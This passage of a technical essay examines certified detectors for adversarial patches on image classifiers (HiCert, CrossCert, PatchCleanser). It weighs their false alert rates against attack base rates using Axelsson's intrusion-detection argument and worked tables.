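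Both measures are needed to see what happens to the 17.5% of ImageNet images that the network misclassifies. At a threshold of 0.8, 11.9% of the test set raises an alert that no permitted patch can remove without correcting the label. Another 4.6% raises an alert that an attacker might remove, and 1.1% gets a wrong label without raising an alert.

Zhou and colleagues manually inspected the images that could not be certified even at a threshold of 0.9. In one group, the mask hides the feature that defines the class. For example, the network classifies a combination lock with a hidden dial as a padlock, with a confidence of 0.95. Images in the other group show two objects from different classes, such as a flagpole in front of a church, which the network classifies as a church with a confidence of 0.96 when the mask covers the flag. In both examples, the network correctly classifies what is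 still visible, so better training would not obviously remove its high confidence. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the part of the image under the mask but outside the patch, and allowing more than one correct label per image.

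## What do false alerts cost in use?

The false alert rate is the share of clean images that trigger an alert. People who respond to alerts also need to know what share of alerts come from real attacks, which depends on how rare attacks are.

Li and colleagues' detector, set up for a 2% patch, raises false alerts on between 9.1% and 25.4% of clean images, the range implied by its published accuracies. If an attacker has patched one image in every 10,000 and the detector catches every attack, it raises between about 910 and 2,540 false alerts for each real one.

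In general, let $a$ be the share of images that carry a patch, $d$ the share of attacks that trigger an alert, and $\varphi$ the false alert rate over all clean images. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{a\,d}{a\,d+(1-a)\,\varphi}.$$

The table gives the number of alerts per real attack when $d=1$.

| False alert rate | One image in 100 attacked | One in 10,000 | One in 1,000,000 |
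|---|---|---|---|
| 25.4% | 26 | 2,541 | 254,000 |
| 9.1% | 10 | 911 | 91,000 |
| 0.8% | 1.8 | 81 | 8,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.01 | 2 | 101 |

The 0.8% row matches Xiang and Mittal's rule at a threshold of 0.8 on the MAE network. The row makes that rule look better than it is, because the rule certifies only 42.4% of images at this setting and so may miss many attacks. But missed attacks change the result much less than false alerts do. If the detector in the second row caught only 70% of attacks, the middle column would rise from 911 to about 1,300.

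### The argument in intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and ignore how rare the event is. In Axelsson's example, a medical test is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

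He then imagines a small office network that logs a million records and suffers two break-ins a day, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-ins. Even if the software catches every break-in, it can raise a false alarm on no more than one event in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day and about 2% of its alarms are real.

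In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the expanded version from 2000, Axelsson also considers the people who answer the alarms. He knew of no experiments with security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These studies suggest that most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half of its alarms are false. With one attack in 10,000 images, a patch detector would reach that point at a false alert rate of 0.01%, about 900 times lower than the lower bound for Li and colleagues' detector.

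One in 10,000 is an illustration, and the true rate will differ between a road sign and a border checkpoint. But the conclusion holds over a wide range of attack rates. At a false alert rate of 9.1%, an attacker would have to patch one image in 12 for half of all alerts to be real.

### Alerts on successive frames

The table treats images as separate events, but a car's camera might take 30 pictures of the same sign as the car approaches. If each picture had an independent 9.1% chance of a false alert, 94% of signs would trigger at least one. Requiring ten alerts among the 30 pictures would remove nearly all of these. If the alerts depended entirely on the sign, 9.1% of signs would trigger an alert in all 30 pictures and the others in none, so the requirement would not remove any false alerts.

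Real footage must fall somewhere between these cases. The speed-limit sign in Photograph B, whose digits disappear under mask 5, keeps its weak spot from one frame to the next, especially if the system crops the sign before classifying it. But Zhou and colleagues found that HiCert often alerts on one image and not on a very similar one of the same class. They suggest taking a few shots of an item in quick succession before deciding, but they don't test this, and they leave the use of information across video frames to future work.

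How the system combines the shots also affects the guarantee. On ImageNet, the strict rule alerts on 24.1% of clean images and certifies 69.3%. Suppose the system takes three shots and accepts the label from the first one that raises no alert. If the shots are independent, all three raise false alerts only 1.4% of the time. But the attacker also gets up to three chances to get a wrong label accepted, so the guarantee holds only when all three shots are certifiable, which happens 33% of the time. If the shots are fully dependent, the false alert rate stays at 24.1% and the certified share at 69.3%. Accepting the first shot without an alert therefore reduces false alerts only to the extent that it also weakens the guarantee.

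### What happens after an alert

The detection papers describe three responses. A driver takes over, a person inspects the item, or another system handles the image.

Huang and colleagues argue that warning the user is more reasonable than making an imprecise prediction, and imagine a driving assistant that reports to the driver how reliable its advice is. In the HiCert paper, Zhou and colleagues describe a checkpoint with face or object recognition, where guards can reduce their scrutiny of people and items that raise no alert. In *CrossCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024) mention discarding the image or passing it to a fallback task together with the warning. McCoyd and colleagues say only that their detector leaves the image unclassified.

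The main experiments in the CrossCert and HiCert papers count alerts and certificates on labelled test images, with no driver, guard or second system to respond. The practical consequences of an alert are therefore assumptions in both papers.

The burden of false alerts depends on what would happen without the detector. Suppose a checkpoint handles 10,000 items a day and each inspection takes 30 seconds. Inspecting everything takes 83 hours of work. If guards inspect only the items that trigger an alert under the strict rule, at the ImageNet rate of 24.1%, they need 20 hours, which saves three quarters of the work. A driver who never had to take over before gets no such saving, and each false alert is an extra interruption.

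A fallback also has to be accurate. Under the strict rule, 24.1% of clean ImageNet images trigger an alert, and the base classifier is right on 55% of those (13.2% of all images). If the fallback does worse than this on the same images, the whole system is less accurate on clean images than the undefended classifier. A person should easily do better. A second network might too, but in an attack it would receive the same patched image, so it also needs a defence against patches.

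### Forced alerts

Xiang and colleagues object to detection because an attacker could make the detector alert every time. The certificate permits this attack, since it guarantees only the correct label or an alert. The attack is also easy. To get a wrong label past the strict rule, a sticker has to make all masked predictions agree on that label, but one changed prediction is enough to trigger an alert. Any sticker that would fool the undefended classifier on a certified image triggers an alert, because the mask that hides the sticker still gives the original label. The attacker may not need any optimisation, and a plain sticker over the digits of a speed-limit sign could be enough.

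The usual metrics don't measure this weakness. A forced alert is not a false alert, because someone attacked the image, and it doesn't lower certified accuracy, because it counts as a success under the certificate.

Frequent false alerts also make the alerts an attacker triggers harder to notice. Axelsson cites old advice among security specialists that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. If a detector alerts on a quarter of clean images, staff get used to false alerts at all hours, and an attacker's alert is easier to miss.

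Still, forcing an alert does less harm than forcing a wrong label if someone can respond to the alert. Forced alerts matter most for a system with no fallback. Such a system gains little from a detector even without an attacker, because false alerts also leave it without a label.

### Certifying that no alert will occur

CrossCert addresses this problem by combining detection with recovery. It gives some images a stronger certificate, which Zhou and colleagues call unwavering. This certificate guarantees that, under any permitted patch, the system returns the same label as on the clean image and raises no alert.

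Running a strict detector next to PatchCleanser would not achieve this. PatchCleanser needs its second round of masks only when the first-round predictions disagree, and a strict detector alerts in exactly those cases. The alert would accompany nearly every label that needed the second round, whether or not the label was correct.

CrossCert instead compares two recovery methods that work in different ways. The main one is PatchCleanser, which supplies the label. The other shows the network many small pieces of the image and takes a majority vote, like Levine and Feizi's strips. If the two labels differ, CrossCert raises an alert. The basic guarantees follow from the recovery certificates:

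1. Suppose both methods are certified to recover the same label. Under any patch, both still return it, so they agree and there is no alert.
2. Suppose only the voting method is certified, and both methods agree on the clean image. If a patch changes PatchCleanser's label, the voting method still returns the original one. The labels differ, and CrossCert alerts.
3. Suppose only PatchCleanser is certified. The returned label cannot change, although an attacker may push the voting method to another label and so force an alert.

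The full version also certifies some images that neither method can recover alone. For each position of the patch, it lists the wrong labels an attacker might be able to get from each method. If the two lists share no label at any position, no patch can make both methods return the same wrong label.

Suppose the voting method classifies 32 strips of a cat picture and counts 18 votes for "cat", 9 for "dog" and 5 for "fox". A sticker at one particular position touches eight strips, which account for 5, 2 and 1 of those votes, leaving 13 for "cat", 7 for "dog" and 4 for "fox". If the attacker turns all eight to "dog", that label wins by 15 to 13. Turning them to "fox" gives only 12, too few to win. Suppose also that "fox" is the only wrong label the clean picture gets under any single mask or pair of masks that hides this position. PatchCleanser could then be wrong only with "fox" and the voting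 method only with "dog", so they cannot agree on a wrong label, and any wrong label at this position triggers an alert.

This analysis required a change to PatchCleanser. The original applies second masks only to copies that disagree with the majority, and returns the majority label if none of these passes the test. That label is still correct on a certified image, but the method can't distinguish this case from a failure. CrossCert's version applies second masks to every copy. On a certified image, the copy in which the patch is hidden then always passes, so CrossCert can safely raise an alert whenever no copy passes.

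The table shows the results with a vision transformer. Clean accuracy ignores alerts.

| Test set | Patch | Clean accuracy | Certified detection | Certified recovery | Certified correct with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 81.7% | 67.8% | 61.9% | 44.7% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 81.8% | 63.2% | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 81.6% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 98.7% | 91.6% | 88.7% | 67.7% |
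| CIFAR-100 | 2.4% | 92.5% | 73.2% | 68.6% | 39.1% |

For a 2% patch on ImageNet, CrossCert guarantees that an attacker can neither change the correct label nor force an alert on 39.5% of images. On another 18.3%, it guarantees the correct label, but an attacker may be able to trigger an alert. CrossCert's detection is weaker in exchange. In the same experiments, Li and colleagues' strict detector certified 74.0% of images for detection, almost 11 points more than CrossCert, though with a better-trained network. The results also depend heavily on the base network. With a ResNet, the share certified correct with no alert fell to 30.4% on ImageNet and 8.7% on CIFAR-100. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their training settings caused the CIFAR-100 result.

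CrossCert returns PatchCleanser's label even when it raises an alert. A driverless car could therefore ignore the alerts and still have PatchCleanser's recovery guarantee on 57.8% of images, which answers the objection for such a car. The alerts are useful only to a system that can act on them, because PatchCleanser alone gives no sign that its label may be wrong.

The CrossCert paper doesn't report a false alert rate. The certificate covers the clean image too, so the 39.5% is also a lower bound on the share of clean images that get a correct label without an alert. The upper bound is the clean accuracy of 81.8%. The actual share is probably well below that, because CrossCert alerts whenever PatchCleanser is right and the voting method is wrong. Li and colleagues' voting method, with a different network, labels between 69.5% and 75.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly. If CrossCert's voting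 method is about as accurate, correctly classified images that trigger false alerts make up at least 6 to 12% of the test set.

Running two recovery methods also takes longer than running one detector. Certifying ImageNet took about 41 hours on a machine with four older graphics cards, or roughly three seconds per image if the 41 hours cover a single patch size. PatchCleanser accounted for 83% of that time.

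### Safety before usefulness

Zhou and colleagues argue in the HiCert paper that a detector should ideally catch every harmful patched image, even if fewer clean images remain usable. As examples of putting safety before usefulness, they cite nuclear plants that interrupt production for maintenance and earthquake warning systems, where many false alarms are accepted.

The argument is sound when a missed attack does far more harm than a false alert, and the published rates show roughly how much more. Compared with no detector, the strict rule on ImageNet adds false alerts on 24.1% of images and protects 69.3% of images. If, as before, an attacker patches one image in 10,000 and every attack on an image without a certificate succeeds, the rule is worth using when a missed attack does more than about 0.241 / (0.0001 × 0.693), or 3,500, times as much harm as a false alert. The next table applies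 the same calculation to each further step.

| Change | Extra false alerts | Extra images protected | Break-even cost of a missed attack, in false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector to strict rule | 24.1% | 69.3% | 3,500 |
| Strict rule to HiCert at 0.8 | 32.5% | 24.5% | 13,000 |
| HiCert at 0.8 to 0.9 | 29.5% | 3.7% | 80,000 |

A crash could easily be 3,500 times as bad as taking a moment of a driver's attention, so safety can justify the strict rule and perhaps HiCert at 0.8, but the last step is much harder to justify. If attacks are 100 times rarer, all three numbers are 100 times larger.

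The calculation assumes that somebody acts on every alert. Axelsson's evidence about plant operators, which comes partly from the industry cited in the safety argument, is a reason to doubt this. Engineers plan maintenance shutdowns, but operators have to judge each alarm as it arrives. If a driver learns to dismiss nine alerts in ten, the detector protects a tenth as many images and its break-even cost is ten times higher. People also rarely get earthquake warnings and can respond to them quickly and easily, whereas a driver whose camera alerts on half of the signs has to deal with alerts continuously.

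### Alerts as refusals on hard images

A better case for frequent alerts is that many of them fall on images the classifier gets wrong without any attack. For a user who wants to avoid wrong labels from any cause, the relevant base rate is the 17.5% of ImageNet images that the MAE network mislabels, not one in 10,000. The strict rule flags 24.1% of images, and mislabeled images make up 10.9 of those 24.1 percentage points, so almost half of the alerts prevent a mistake.

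Comparing the base classifier's accuracy on images that raise no alert with its accuracy on images that do shows whether alerts fall at random. If they did, both accuracies would be 82.5%. Zhou and colleagues report the first, and the second can be calculated from their breakdown of the test set.

| Detector | Share of images with an alert | Accuracy among silent images | Accuracy among alerted images |
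|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and Mittal's rule, 0.5 | 8.0% | 84.7% | 58% |
| Strict rule | 24.1% | 91.3% | 55% |
| HiCert, 0.5 | 34.9% | 94.3% | 60% |
| HiCert, 0.8 | 56.6% | 97.5% | 71% |
| HiCert, 0.9 | 86.1% | 98.6% | 80% |

Alerts under the strict rule selectively flag images that are hard to classify, and Huang and colleagues' published figures for their ViT give almost the same result, 91% and 55%. HiCert's alerts become less selective as its threshold rises, and at 0.9 the alerted images are nearly as easy to classify as the full test set.

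An image that is hard for the network may be easy for a person. If a 30 km/h sign is flagged because the classifier fails when the digits are masked, the person checking it will see a clear sign. Under the strict rule, they will find that the classifier's label was right more than half the time. Checking such an image takes little effort, but people who do it repeatedly learn to ignore alerts.

A system can refuse hard images without a patch detector, by refusing those the classifier is least confident about. To test whether alerts do better, one would refuse the least confident 24.1% of ImageNet images and compare the accuracy on the rest with the strict rule's 91.3%. Refusing by confidence takes one run of the network, while the detector has to run it on 36 masked copies. The comparison matters especially for HiCert, whose extra alerts are also triggered by low confidence, though on masked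 copies. HiCert's main results don't include this comparison, so we can't tell from the table whether the detector is better at refusing images than a plain confidence limit.

Even if the plain limit did better on clean images, it would not replace the detector. A patch can make the network highly confident in a wrong label, and a rule based only on the network's confidence on the whole image gives no guarantee against that.
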